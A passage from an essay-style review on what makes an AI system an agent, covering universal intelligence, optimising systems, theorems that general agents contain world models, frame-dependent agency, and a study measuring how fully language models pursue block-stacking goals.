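Changing the reference machine can also give the best agent a score near the bottom. On any given machine, the highest-scoring agent is AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. To lower its score, one finds out which action it takes first, then chooses a new machine that gives 99.9% of the weight to an environment where that action leads to no reward ever and any other first action leads to full reward. On the new machine,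 the original AIXI scores at most 0.001, and agents that start with a different action score at least 0.999. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

One could object that these machines are contrived and that a more natural one would give better results. Legg and Hutter noticed the problem in 2007. They expected switching between simple machines to make little difference to the scores of highly capable agents, and they found that natural choices of machine had little effect on their ranking of simple learners. One could also require short translation programs in both directions between the chosen machine and a standard one. Leike and Hutter object that this only moves the problem to the choice of the standard machine. Their figures also suggest that the requirement would rule out few of the problematic machines. They can build a machine on which AIXI follows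 a fixed policy until the policy's expected reward falls below one thousandth, and running the ordinary machine on this one takes only ten extra bits.

Another option is to drop the weights and rank one agent above another only if it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter proved that this ranks no agent above any other across all computable environments, because for every policy there is some environment that rewards it and punishes the others. The comparison can work on a smaller set of environments, but the ranking then depends on which ones someone chooses.

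*Universal Intelligence* is most useful when people state the range of environments they are assuming. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports part of this approach. It endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to simplicity. The claim that one assistant is more flexible than another is clear once someone has listed the tasks and their weights.

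### Optimising systems

Universal intelligence needs an agent that one can lift out of one environment and put into another. In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint drops the separation between agent and environment. He considers a whole physical system, including both whatever does the work and whatever it works on. It is an optimising system if it has three features:

1. There is a small set of target configurations.
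2. The system tends to reach the target set from anywhere in a larger set of starting points, called the basin of attraction.
3. It still does so if something disturbs it along the way.

One example is a computer calculating the square root of 2. The program starts with a guess x and repeatedly moves it downhill on the curve (x² − 2)², which reaches 0 when x² = 2. Each step subtracts a small multiple of the slope, 4x(x² − 2). If the multiple is 0.05, a first guess of 1 becomes 1.2, then 1.33, then 1.39. If someone then overwrites the guess with 1.6, the next two values are 1.421 and 1.415, again approaching 1.414. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such interference. Flint writes that the first guess can be any number, but this basin also has limits, since a guess of 0 never moves and a guess of −1 leads to −1.414.

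A marble in a bowl also counts as an optimising system, and Flint accepts this because he treats optimisation as a matter of degree. A ball in a valley recovers from a push but not from a barrier across the slope. A robot in the valley whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom can lift it over the barrier. The system with the robot is a stronger optimising system because it recovers from more kinds of disturbance. It is also more fragile in one respect, since changing a single bit of the robot's memory might disable the robot.

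The definition excludes billiard balls and bottle caps. Billiard balls eventually come to rest, but nudging one changes their final arrangement. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it doesn't bring the water there from a wider range of places, and a molecule that gets out has no tendency to return. Flint doesn't say how much smaller than the basin the target set has to be, so some cases remain undecided. He calls the universe's drift towards disorder an extremely weak case at best, since almost all its possible configurations are already disordered.

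Flint also asks how easily a system can be retargeted, meaning that a tiny physical change gives it a different target while it remains an optimising system. Changing a few memory cells can make a robot carry a vase to a different room, but no comparably small change will make a ball roll to a different part of the valley. A tree is in between, because changing the shape of its leaves would mean changing the genes in all its cells at once. Flint suggests that retargetability may help capture something like the idea of an agent, and it also matters in theorems about which systems seek power. The library agent is very retargetable, since changing one word of its goal redirects the model, scaffold and web searches towards a different file.

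But the account doesn't identify which part of that arrangement is the agent. In some systems, such as the robot and its vase, one part clearly optimises the rest, but in others no part does. A tree cut off at the base will sprout a new trunk, yet it makes little sense to ask which part of the tree is optimising the rest, because its DNA can't do anything without the cells that read it and the roots and leaves that feed those cells.

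Flint thinks one can only ask whether a whole system optimises, not which part of it is the optimiser, just as there is no answer to whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting. Someone trying to make money would fail without a liver, but on this view there is no answer to whether the liver is an optimiser that works towards a high bank balance. This avoids the absurd conclusion that it is one, but it's inconvenient for anyone who needs to know which component to switch off or whose goals to worry about.

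### A model of the world recovered from choices

In the abstract of *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) ask whether world models are necessary for "flexible, goal-directed behaviour", which is very close to Herd's wording. The paper shares two authors with *Discovering Agents*. A world model here is a set of estimates of what each action will lead to in each situation. Some researchers had argued that an agent could do without one by reacting directly to what it senses. Richens, Abel and colleagues proved that this is impossible for an agent that does well enough on a wide range of goals with several steps.

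The proof makes assumptions about the environment, the goals and the agent:

- The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, and every state is reachable from every other. The chance of each next state depends only on the present state and action, and it never changes. The agent can see the state completely.
- A basic goal is to reach some state or take some action now, at the next step, or eventually. One can chain up to n of these together in a fixed order, where n is the goal's depth. One can also offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have the goal of either carrying out a long repair or finding an engineer.
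- The agent always picks a definite action, given the goal and what has happened so far. For every goal of depth n or less, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance. The number δ is its maximum failure rate.

Unlike many theorems about agents, this one doesn't assume that the agent is rational, only that it is competent.

Let P be the true probability that an action in one state leads to some other state, and let P̂ be the estimate that one can recover from the agent's policy. The theorem guarantees that

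|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

Suppose the mouse on the ice can return to the middle square and try again repeatedly, and each attempt to move right succeeds with probability P = 0.75. If it can handle goals of depth 51 with a failure rate of at most 10%, the recovered estimate of P is off by at most √(0.375/45), or about 0.09. A mouse with a failure rate of at most 90% would give the same bound if it could handle goals of depth 451. So even an unreliable agent must contain an accurate model if its limited success extends to deep enough goals. The guarantee is weaker for rare events, since an error of 0.01 is small when P is 0.75 but is ten times P when P is 0.001.

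### Reading the model out of the agent

To recover the estimate, one gives the agent a series of goals with two alternatives and watches which one it goes for. For the mouse, it could work like this:

1. Offer the mouse a goal with two ways to succeed. It can start by going left, then set off to the right from the middle square ten times and arrive on the right at most r times. Or it can start by going right, do the same ten trials, and arrive on the right more than r times.
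2. Note its first move, which commits it to one of the alternatives.
3. Repeat this for every r from 0 to 10, and find where the mouse switches from "more than r" to "at most r".

When r is 7, "more than 7" succeeds 53% of the time and "at most 7" succeeds 47% of the time, so an optimal mouse starts by going right. When r is 8, "at most 8" succeeds 76% of the time, so it starts by going left. It switches here only if P is between about 0.74 and 0.84. More trials narrow the range. If the mouse makes mistakes, the switching point is less sharp, which is why the error bound depends on δ. Doing this for every state, action and outcome gives a complete model of the environment.

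The mouse's choices depend on P, so anyone who knows enough of them can work out P, even if the mouse never reports a probability or stores a number anywhere. In this sense, Richens and colleagues describe learning such a policy as "informationally equivalent" to learning a world model.

The argument fails for agents that pursue only immediate goals. The bound is useless when n = 1 because it divides by zero, and Richens and colleagues proved separately that no better method exists. For an immediate goal, an agent only has to know which action is most likely to work. If it goes right to reach the right-hand side, going right must be at least as likely to work as going left, but the chances might be 75% and 25% or 5% and 1%. An agent can therefore be perfect at immediate goals even though its choices set no limit on the probability of any particular outcome.

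The researchers also tested the method on agents in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. All of these agents failed completely at some goals of every depth, which violates the theorem's assumption. The recovered models still had a low average error and became more accurate as the agents mastered longer goals. This suggests the result doesn't require an agent to do reasonably well at every goal, at least in a small artificial world.

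### How general does a general agent have to be?

The original theorem covers only agents that never choose at random and can fully observe their environment. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed both restrictions. If the agent chooses at random, its failure rate must be below one half and the recovered model is less accurate, but the agent can't avoid learning about its environment by randomising.

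In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) are more doubtful that such general agents exist. They proved that if an agent is less than perfect and reacts only to the present state and its goal, then for any failure rate below 100%, some deep enough goal will make it exceed that rate. Because small shortfalls can multiply, an agent that is 99% as reliable as possible at one step may be only 37% as reliable as possible over 100 such steps. This doesn't contradict the theorem of Richens and colleagues, which sets a maximum depth, but it makes long goals a very demanding test.

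Their alternative is to certify an agent's knowledge one transition at a time. Completing a task on the web often depends on one step, such as logging in, and an agent can succeed without understanding most other websites. If it does well on goals that test one particular transition, then for δ below one half the error is at most

1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

With P = 0.75, n = 50 and δ = 0.1, this is about 0.04, compared with 0.09 under the original bound. But Lu and colleagues' certification algorithm needs the true value of P as an input, so a tester can use it to check whether an agent knows something the tester already knows, but not to learn anything new about the environment.

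### What follows for the loose definition

The theorem supports part of the idea behind "flexibly pursue goals". If a system can achieve many different goals that each take many steps, its success must reflect how its environment works, and reflexes that ignore the consequences of actions won't be enough. But Herd's definition sets no minimum success rate, range of goals or number of steps. So even if Auto-GPT is an agent in Herd's sense, we can't conclude that it has an accurate model of anything. Such a program also can't see most of the web at any moment, and the web changes constantly.

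Even when the theorem applies, it doesn't show that an agent uses a model to plan. Richens and colleagues say so explicitly. It also doesn't show what the agent would pursue without being given a goal, since the experimenter supplies every goal in the proof.

The theorem also concerns one unchanging environment. A fixed policy might handle thousands of goals on today's ice, and so contain an accurate figure for how slippery it is, yet fail when the ice changes. The policy would count as a general agent under the theorem, but that alone would not make it an agent under the causal definition. Richens and colleagues also point out that coping with changed environments requires strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals. When two features of the world change together, an agent may be able to plan perfectly well without knowing which causes the other, but it needs to know this if someone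 might intervene on one of them.

An enormous table that listed the best action for every goal and history would also satisfy the theorem. Legg and Hutter addressed a similar case, the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine that holds conversations by looking up its answers. They replied that they didn't care whether an agent used a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table, provided it worked in a wide range of environments. This position is reasonable for measuring capability but less satisfying for someone who thinks pursuing a goal involves having beliefs and acting on them.

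### Internal states as beliefs

Biehl's thesis had left goal pursuit undefined, and he later helped to propose a definition based on what happens inside a system. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, start with a machine that receives inputs, changes its internal state, and produces outputs that depend only on that state. A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) is a problem in which one must act to gain reward without seeing the full state of the world. The machine can be interpreted as solving such a problem if it meets three conditions:

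1. Each internal state corresponds to a belief, a set of probabilities for the possible states of some world.
2. When an input arrives, the machine moves to a state whose belief is the one that Bayes' rule would give.
3. Its output is always the best action for its current belief, given the rewards in the problem.

In their example, the internal state is a number m between 0 and 1, which one can read as the probability that a hidden world is in state 1 rather than state 2. The machine outputs action 1 if m is below 0.1188 and action 2 otherwise.

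Suppose m is 0.5, so the machine takes action 2. In the imagined world, this action leads to state 1 with probability 0.5 from state 1 and 0.4 from state 2, so the probability of state 1 becomes 0.45. The machine then receives input 2, which has a probability of 0.1 in state 1 and 0.6 in state 2. By Bayes' rule, the probability of state 1 is now 0.045/(0.045 + 0.33) = 0.12, and the machine's own rule also moves m to 0.12. Another input of 2 lowers m to about 0.105, again matching Bayes' rule, and the machine switches to action 1. The control theorist Edward Sondik had already shown that switching at this threshold is optimal for the problem.

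These beliefs only have to be consistent. The hidden world is part of the interpretation and may be nothing like the machine's real surroundings. A mouse with a mistaken idea of where cheese comes from could update its beliefs perfectly, always choose the best action according to them, and still starve. It would meet Biehl and Virgo's conditions but do badly on any measure of success. The enormous table, in contrast, could get excellent results while its internal states follow no consistent pattern of belief.

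The conditions require exact Bayesian updating and optimal actions, so an agentised language model would almost certainly fail them. Checking them also requires knowing how the system works inside. Yet a device that always does the same thing meets them, because one can imagine a world with a single state in which that action earns the most reward. The device resembles Dennett's lectern, in that attributing beliefs to it doesn't help anyone predict what it does. Biehl and Virgo partly avoid the problem by using "agent" for the system together with an interpretation, so the device is an agent only relative to a trivial interpretation.

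Other work in the same research programme has moved back towards outward behaviour. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) interprets a system's visible behaviour and ignores its internal states. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) connect success with belief in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*. As *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) restates their theorem, whenever an agent can perform a regulation task, such as keeping a room at a steady temperature, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment and updating them from what it senses. The observer supplies this interpretation, so the theorem doesn't show that the agent stores those beliefs anywhere.

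## Which part of an agentised language model is the agent

The definitions so far all apply to a system that somebody has already marked off from its surroundings. There are several ways to draw that boundary for an agentised language model, and whether the system inside it is an agent can depend on which one is used.

Suppose a company uses such a system to book business trips, with the instruction to send staff by train and never by plane. The system has a train tool, which buys train tickets, and a flight tool, which buys plane tickets. A faulty update then crosses them over, so that the train tool buys plane tickets and the flight tool buys train tickets. The fault affects every later booking. What the system can find out about it varies:

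- **Notice:** an engineer adds a sentence to the prompt explaining that the tools are the wrong way round.
- **Visible results:** nobody mentions the fault, but each tool returns a copy of the ticket. The scaffold keeps these copies in the context, the text that the model receives.
- **No sign:** each tool returns only the word "booked".

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI systems that take actions, separates the model, the environment, and the "harness", or scaffold, that manages context and action. One candidate for the agent is the model's weights, the numbers set by training. Another is the weights together with the scaffold and the context. A third is the training process, which counts as an agent under the creation-process rule in *Discovering Agents*. An example of the third is a case where developers train the model with the tools already crossed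 and reward it for buying train tickets.

The table gives the answers to the causal definition's question: would this candidate adapt its policy to the new effects of its actions?

| Candidate | Notice | Visible results | No sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | No, the rule from text to output stays the same | No, for the same reason | No, for the same reason |
| Weights, scaffold and context | Yes, if the model follows the notice | Yes, but probably after a wrong ticket | No, the model's input is the same as before |
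| Training process | Yes, the reward favours following the notice | Yes, the reward favours the flight tool | Yes, if the developers can see the tickets |

The last column is an unfair test of the complete system, because the causal definition concerns only changes that the system is aware of. A human travel agent who saw only the word "booked" would also keep buying plane tickets, and we would still call her an agent. The training process can do better because the reward carries information about the tickets that the model never receives.

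### How a model with frozen weights can adapt

The same frozen model is not an agent when considered on its own, but is one when considered as part of the complete system. As with the model that read about the altered heater, the answer depends on what "policy" means.

Let π(a | r, c) be the probability that the model calls tool a, given a request r and the rest of the context c. Suppose the model calls the train tool with probability 0.98 before the notice and 0.03 after it. The function π stays the same throughout, and if the engineer deletes the notice, the probability returns to 0.98. But each context c gives a rule for handling requests, π_c(a | r), and the notice changes that rule. The system therefore adapted as soon as the notice arrived if "policy" means π_c, but did not adapt if it means π.

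Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, describe several techniques that work this way. In few-shot learning, a user puts a few examples in the prompt, and the model follows their pattern without any change to its weights. Memory systems store summaries of earlier text and feed them back to the model later. Asking a model to review its last output and correct the mistakes can also greatly improve its performance. Barandiaran and Almendros compare the bare model to Leonard Shelby, the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs to pursue his goal, so anyone trying to predict what he will do next has to read his notes.

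The adaptation can also happen outside the model. An engineer could add a few lines of ordinary code that compare each ticket with the request and swap the two tools after a mismatch. The model would keep calling the train tool, and staff would get train tickets again. Conversely, a scaffold that deleted every ticket before the next booking could make a capable model repeat its mistake indefinitely. A test of the complete system therefore doesn't show which component is responsible for the result.

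Herd's loose definition refers only to "things" that flexibly pursue goals. His phrase "agentized LLMs" suggests that the model becomes the agent, but his evidence came from transcripts of a model and a scaffold working together. The training process could also fit the definition, since it finds many ways to increase reward, though few people who call Auto-GPT an agent are referring to its training.

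### Four conditions for being an agent

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), wanted a definition that would settle where an agent begins and ends as well as what it does. They state three conditions and include adaptation in their final definition. Later writers count adaptation as a fourth condition:

1. **Individuality.** The system distinguishes itself from its surroundings. A gas in a container doesn't, because only the container holds it together.
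2. **Being the source of action.** The system drives its interaction with the environment. A kitten benefits when its mother warms it, but the mother is the one acting.
3. **Norms.** The system has standards of its own by which its actions can succeed or fail. The tremors of Parkinson's disease originate in the person's body but don't serve any norm of theirs.
4. **Adaptation.** The system changes how it interacts with the environment in ways that help to keep it going.

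A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all four. Its metabolism builds the membrane that separates it from the water, and it powers its own movement. It will die without food, and it adjusts its swimming accordingly.

Barandiaran and colleagues require only that an agent can sometimes change the terms of its interaction with the world. A gliding bird is the source of its action even though it uses the wind's energy. Statistical measures of influence aren't enough to identify the source of an action either. Someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it move in much the same way for most of the descent, but the diver is acting because she changed the terms of her interaction with the world when she jumped.

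Barandiaran and colleagues argue that an agent's boundary can't come from an observer. A desk, a pen and a lamp form a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them. If agents were like this, each would need an observer to mark it off. That observer would also be an agent, so it would need another observer, and so on. They instead look for processes that keep one another going. A process belongs to the system if it depends on at least one other process in the network, supports at least one other, and would tend to run down on its own. Living things meet this test, but Barandiaran and colleagues leave open whether other networks, such as a set of habits, could meet it too.

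### The argument that agency depends on a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, start from the same four conditions and reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They argue, with one premise per condition, that nobody can judge whether a system meets any of the four without first making a choice that the system doesn't settle. They call the four choices together a reference frame.

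The boundary between an agent and its surroundings is a choice. Niels Bohr gave the example of a stick in a person's hand, which can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings. Similarly, one can draw the boundary of a learning program around its entire neural network or only the last few layers, and the optimal policy may differ between the two. In the travel example, if the boundary includes the tools, the faulty update is a change inside the agent rather than a change in what its actions do.

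The usual mathematical definitions can't, on their own, determine which part of an agentised language model is the agent. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) defines an agent as a rule that turns histories into actions and an environment as a rule that turns histories into observations. Swapping the words "action" and "observation" turns each definition into the other. A language model and its scaffold exchange text in both directions, so either can be treated as the agent and the other as its environment.

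**The source of an action depends on the choice of variables.** When a wrecking ball knocks down a wall, one could say that the wall performs the action of falling, though it seems more natural to credit the ball and its operator. Abel and colleagues take the causal definition as a more exact way to decide such cases, but its results depend on which variables a researcher includes, as *Discovering Agents* acknowledges. If the diagram leaves out a utility, the paper's algorithm labels the variables that feed into it as utilities. If the diagram leaves out a decision, the algorithm labels the variables that the decision affects as decisions. In the travel example, the tool call affects the ticket, and the ticket affects the journey, which is what the company cares about. The ticket becomes a utility if the researcher leaves out the journey, or a decision if the researcher leaves out the tool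 call instead.

**Whether a system has a goal depends on which goals count.** Every system that produces outputs acts as if it had some goal. For example, a broken thermostat that always gives the setting 20°C acts as if its goal were to give that setting. A goal that assigns every outcome a value of 0 fits any system, because it makes all behaviour optimal. An observer needs a further principle to exclude such goals, such as a preference for simple goals or for goals that help to predict the system.

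**Adaptation depends on which changes count.** A fixed rule can look adaptive because it gives different outputs for different inputs, or rigid because it always treats the same input the same way. This is the difference between π_c and π in the travel example. Abel and colleagues quote Lotfi Zadeh's 1963 remark that every system is adaptive with respect to something, so the useful question is what it adapts to.

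They conclude that agency depends on a frame, because a system is an agent only if it meets the last three conditions within some boundary, and all of these depend on a frame.

This last step doesn't quite follow. Suppose a system has a goal but doesn't adapt under one frame, and adapts but has no goal under another. Both properties depend on the frame, yet the system is not an agent under either frame. Some of the premises are also weaker than the conclusion. For example, the premise about the source of an action is only that two plausible sets of variables give different answers in some cases. Some systems, perhaps including people, might therefore count as agents under every reasonable frame. Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a proof and the formal definition of a frame to later work.

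### Whether this makes agency arbitrary

Something can depend on a frame without being a matter of opinion, even if the choices in the frame are arbitrary, as Abel and colleagues say. A passenger sitting on a train may be moving at 200 kilometres an hour relative to the track and not at all relative to her seat, and anyone who knows which frame is in use can check either figure. Likewise, once a researcher has specified the complete travel system and taken "policy" to mean π_c, anyone with access can test whether it adapts by crossing the tools.

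The comparison with motion is limited because no formula converts a judgement about whether the complete system is an agent into a judgement about whether its weights are. Researchers have to examine each separately. With motion, subtracting the train's speed from the passenger's speed relative to the ground gives the passenger's speed relative to the train.

Frames can also be wrong. *Discovering Agents* gives the example of actor-critic training, in which an actor chooses actions and a critic predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor's utility is the critic's rating of the action it chose, and the critic's utility is the accuracy of its predictions. A detailed diagram that shows two agents is accurate, and so is a diagram with fewer variables that shows a single agent pursuing reward. But a diagram that treats only the critic as an agent wrongly implies that the system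 isn't trying to influence its reward. Someone who relied on it in a safety analysis would miss what the system was trying to do.

The paper also advises choosing variables that matter to the question and that researchers know how to measure and change. The values of a variable should cover every possibility without overlapping, and no value of one variable should logically rule out a value of another. Abel and colleagues, drawing on Dennett's intentional stance, also suggest choosing the frame that predicts or explains the most. One of their examples is a rock whose goal is to convince everyone that it's a rock. A frame that allows this goal doesn't help anyone predict the rock's behaviour.

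Their argument therefore gives a good reason to state the frame, but it doesn't show that every frame is equally good. Which frame is best often depends on the purpose. An engineer who wants the right tickets tomorrow should study the complete system, while a developer who wants to know what another round of training would produce should study the training process.

Barandiaran and colleagues could reply that a bacterium has a boundary before anyone chooses one. *A Matter of Time* (2026) similarly treats Markov blankets as redescriptions of an organisation that already exists. These blankets are statistical boundaries between a system and its surroundings, and Abel and colleagues mention them as one way to define a frame. The reply is reasonable for a bacterium, but Barandiaran and colleagues also expect most natural agents to contain several self-maintaining networks, including metabolic,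 immune and neural ones. Anyone asking about an agent therefore still has to specify which network they mean. If a language-model system maintains no network of its own, somebody else has to choose its boundary.

### The objection from self-made boundaries and goals

Barandiaran and Almendros argue that large language models are not autonomous agents, partly because people build the models and keep them running, while a model's own activity doesn't produce or sustain the model. It's even hard to say what the system is. It could be the text passing through the model, the fixed operations that transform it, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever the text is about.

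They also find that these models have no norms of their own. During training, the measure of error comes from outside, and nothing is at stake for the model if it fails. As evidence, they point out that a model can often identify its mistakes when asked but doesn't notice them otherwise. They add that reasoning models now often have this kind of checking built in, which weakens the evidence.

They only partly deny that a language model is the source of its actions. A bare model just responds to the prompts it receives, but a model in a loop can also shape its later inputs, because its outputs become part of them. They still deny that the loop makes it a genuine agent, since the model has neither individuality nor norms of its own. They prefer to call ChatGPT a "library-that-talks".

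People who need only a functional notion of agency, which depends on how a system responds and not on what it is made of or where its goals came from, can accept nearly all of this. The travel system didn't choose to prefer trains and loses nothing by booking a plane, but it still matters whether it changes tools after reading the notice. Human travel agents also get many of their goals from an employer. Barandiaran and colleagues would answer that a person makes such norms their own and is affected by success or failure. That difference is real and may matter for questions about what is good or bad for a system, but it doesn't help predict which ticket the system will buy.

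The disagreement is partly about the word "autonomous". Barandiaran and Almendros acknowledge that theories that define the mind by how it processes information can easily count these models as agents. They reject such theories as too liberal because they think an action, unlike an event, must have a purpose for whoever performs it. A system can fail their test and still be an agent under the causal definition.

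### The objection from unstable identity

In *Position*, Elija Perrier and Michael Timothy Bennett object that it's often unclear whether there is one agent that stays the same. They say a system must meet four conditions before anyone can credit it with plans or goals. An observer must be able to tell it apart from its environment and from other agents. It must remain the same agent during a session, and it must also remain the same from one session to the next. Its actions and its descriptions of itself must not contradict each other.

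They trace the failure of language-model agents on these conditions to four features of the underlying models: they keep no record between calls, their outputs are partly random, small changes in wording can produce large changes in what they do, and they receive information about the world only as tokens. Scaffolds reduce these problems but don't remove them. A memory store, for example, only adds text to the prompt. The travel system might save a note on Monday about the crossed tools and then book a plane on Tuesday because a summary left the note out.

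Shared memory can also make agents harder to count. Suppose the company runs two copies of the travel system that use the same model and share a memory store. One copy discovers the fault and saves a note, and the other reads the note and changes tools. They could be two agents that communicate or one agent working in two places, and nothing in the software determines which.

A functional answer is to specify a configuration, including the model version, scaffold, memory store and permissions, and test it. This works even if the configuration behaves randomly, because a policy can be random. If two copies share a memory, the researcher can test them separately or together, depending on the result needed.

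Perrier and Bennett consider the reply that only functionality matters. They accept that the effects of unstable identity are largely an empirical question and may be small in some cases, but think they could be serious in complex, high-stakes planning. They add that a person persists however others describe him, and a company persists through reliable legal practices, but a language-model agent has no comparable foundation.

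Perrier and Bennett are right that a functional notion of agency can't ignore stability. A company that relies on a system for a month needs it to pursue the same goal all month. But losing track of a goal is already a functional failure, and tests can measure how reliably a system keeps to its goals without first settling what makes something the same agent. They propose measuring these properties before, during and after deployment. Their claim that language-model agents struggle under any definition goes too far, because the causal definition requires adaptation but not a lasting identity, and the travel system can meet it within a single session.

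### The objection that agency is a social relation

In *Agents without Agency* (2025), Timaite and Castelle reject the assumption, shared by most of this debate, that agency is a property of an individual system. Drawing on sociology and anthropology, they argue that people attribute agency to one another, and sometimes to other things, as part of holding them accountable. On this view, researchers should ask when people start to treat an AI system as an agent.

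They use an account of agency with two dimensions, flexibility and accountability. Flexibility covers controlling one's behaviour, designing it to accomplish something, and anticipating how others will react. Accountability covers being open to praise or blame, having a right to act, and having a duty to act. They compared six definitions of an agent from AI research in the 1990s and found that all six included control and design, but only Cristiano Castelfranchi's included anticipation or any part of accountability. Like the other five, Herd's definition, "flexibly pursue goals", doesn't mention accountability.

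Timaite and Castelle worry that if the public comes to believe that AI systems are agents, companies may find it easier to shift blame onto them. The firm that sold the travel system could claim that the agent chose the flights. Timaite and Castelle suggest asking users whether they would blame such a system, consider it answerable for its actions, or give it a gift and expect one in return. They think these questions sound absurd for current systems, partly because the models don't keep learning, which makes blame pointless.

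That last argument applies more to the weights than to the complete system. If the scaffold saves a complaint about a plane ticket, the complaint can change the next booking. Complaining therefore isn't pointless, though the change may not amount to accepting blame.

Timaite and Castelle also disagree with Barandiaran and Almendros, although both pairs are sceptical about AI agents. Barandiaran and Almendros think agency comes from a system's own organisation, whatever anyone thinks of it, while Timaite and Castelle think it comes from how others treat the system. Timaite and Castelle therefore write that language models already are agents for the researchers who treat them that way. If a country made AI systems legally accountable, Timaite and Castelle might have to revise their verdict, but Barandiaran and Almendros would not.

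The functional reply is that whether a system adapts is a separate question from who is accountable for it. A mouse that changes direction when someone moves the cheese is adapting, though nobody holds it accountable. The firm that sold the travel system can owe the company a refund whether or not the system is an agent. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* also treats authority separately, as a question of which changes a system may initiate and whose authorisation it needs.

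Functional tests can also help assign responsibility to people. If the model calls the flight tool whenever the notice is in its prompt, but the scaffold sometimes removes the notice, the fault lies with whoever wrote or configured the scaffold. Calling the complete system "the agent" would hide this, so Timaite and Castelle have good reason to be suspicious of the word when a company uses it to explain what went wrong.

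## How fully language models pursue the goals they are given

A language model may do badly at a task because it lacks the skills or because it doesn't use the skills it has. Suppose two models each score 60 on a task where random choices would score 30. Separate tests of their skills suggest that model A could have scored 90, while model B could have scored only 60. On these estimates, B scored as high as its skills allowed, while A got only halfway from chance to its best possible score.

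A measure that considers only behaviour in the task itself, such as maximum entropy goal-directedness, can't distinguish A from B if they behave the same way. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore define goal-directedness as the "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". Their formula is

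GD(π, c, R) = (E[R_π] − E[R_π₀]) / (max E[R_π′] − E[R_π₀])

E[R_π] is the average score that the system's policy π achieves, and π₀ is a policy that acts at random. The maximum is over every policy π′ available to a system with capabilities c. Model A scores (60 − 30)/(90 − 30) = 0.5, and model B scores 1. A score of 0 means the system did no better than chance, and a score above 1 means the testers underestimated what it could do.

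### Stacking blocks

Finding out what a model could have scored is the hard part, so Everitt and colleagues chose tasks that divide into smaller ones and tested models on each smaller task separately. All the tasks use three to five simulated blocks, each 5 to 10 centimetres tall.

| Task | What the model has to do | Skills tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and stack the two tallest | Estimating a block's height |
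| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers, with the shorter as tall as possible | Thinking of arrangements, working out their heights, picking the best |
| Plan and execute | Solve the same problem and build the towers | The same three, plus building a given arrangement |
| Combined | Plan and build the towers from blocks of unknown height | All five |

When the heights are unknown, the model can measure a block as often as it likes, but each reading is noisy. For an 8-centimetre block, a typical reading is off by about 0.8 centimetres. Averaging 16 readings cuts the typical error to about 0.2. For information gathering, the researchers estimated what a model could achieve as follows:

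1. Ask the model to estimate the height of one block, with nothing else to do, and record its error. Repeat this many times.
2. Take the true heights of the blocks in a run of the tower task, and add one of the recorded errors, chosen at random, to each.
3. Pick the two blocks that now seem tallest, and note their true combined height.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 in 10,000 simulations and take the average.

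Suppose the true heights are 9.0, 8.2 and 7.9 centimetres and the errors are +0.1, −0.3 and +0.2. The estimates are then 9.1, 7.9 and 8.1, so the simulation picks the first and third blocks, which make a tower of 16.9 centimetres. The best possible tower is 17.2 centimetres, but a model that measures this badly can count as fully goal-directed without reaching it.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most did not fully use their abilities, especially when they had to gather information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but they still seemed to fall slightly short on the two tasks that involved measuring, though the gap was small enough that it could be due to chance. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run,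 Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take multiple measurements, and then continued without taking any more.

The results for building show why success and goal-directedness can differ. No model did the plan-and-execute task perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highly on goal-directedness because they built about as well within that task as they did when building was their only job. GPT-4o was nearly perfect when it only had to build but did no better than the others on the larger task, which lowered its score.

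Even if models get worse as a conversation gets longer, that doesn't fully explain why they fall short. When the researchers led the three Gemini models through the small tasks one after another in a single conversation, the models generally did better than when they had to organise the work themselves. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" also improved its results, but they stayed well below what it could have achieved.

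The method assumes that a model makes a full effort on the small tests. If it doesn't, the estimate of its abilities will be too low and its goal-directedness score too high. The score also measures only how fully the model pursues the goal in the prompt. If developers trained the model to finish promptly, it could be serving that goal well when it stops measuring early.

In terms of Herd's definition, these tasks mostly test whether a model pursues a goal, and less whether it does so flexibly, since taking a fifth measurement requires no new method. The plan and execute task also tests recovery from disturbances. The simulation had a 20% chance of replacing each of the model's actions with a random one and a 20% chance of inserting an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. In an extra task, the tower collapsed at a certain height, and the model could rebuild it or give up. Models with higher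 goal-directedness scores tended to rebuild more, though the Gemini models didn't fit the pattern.

All eight models are old by the standards of December 2026. The researchers also had to leave out reasoning models, which often made up the simulation's replies instead of waiting for them. The study is good evidence that a model's goal-directedness can fall short of its abilities, but it can't show how large the gap is in current agents.

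### Reading a model's map

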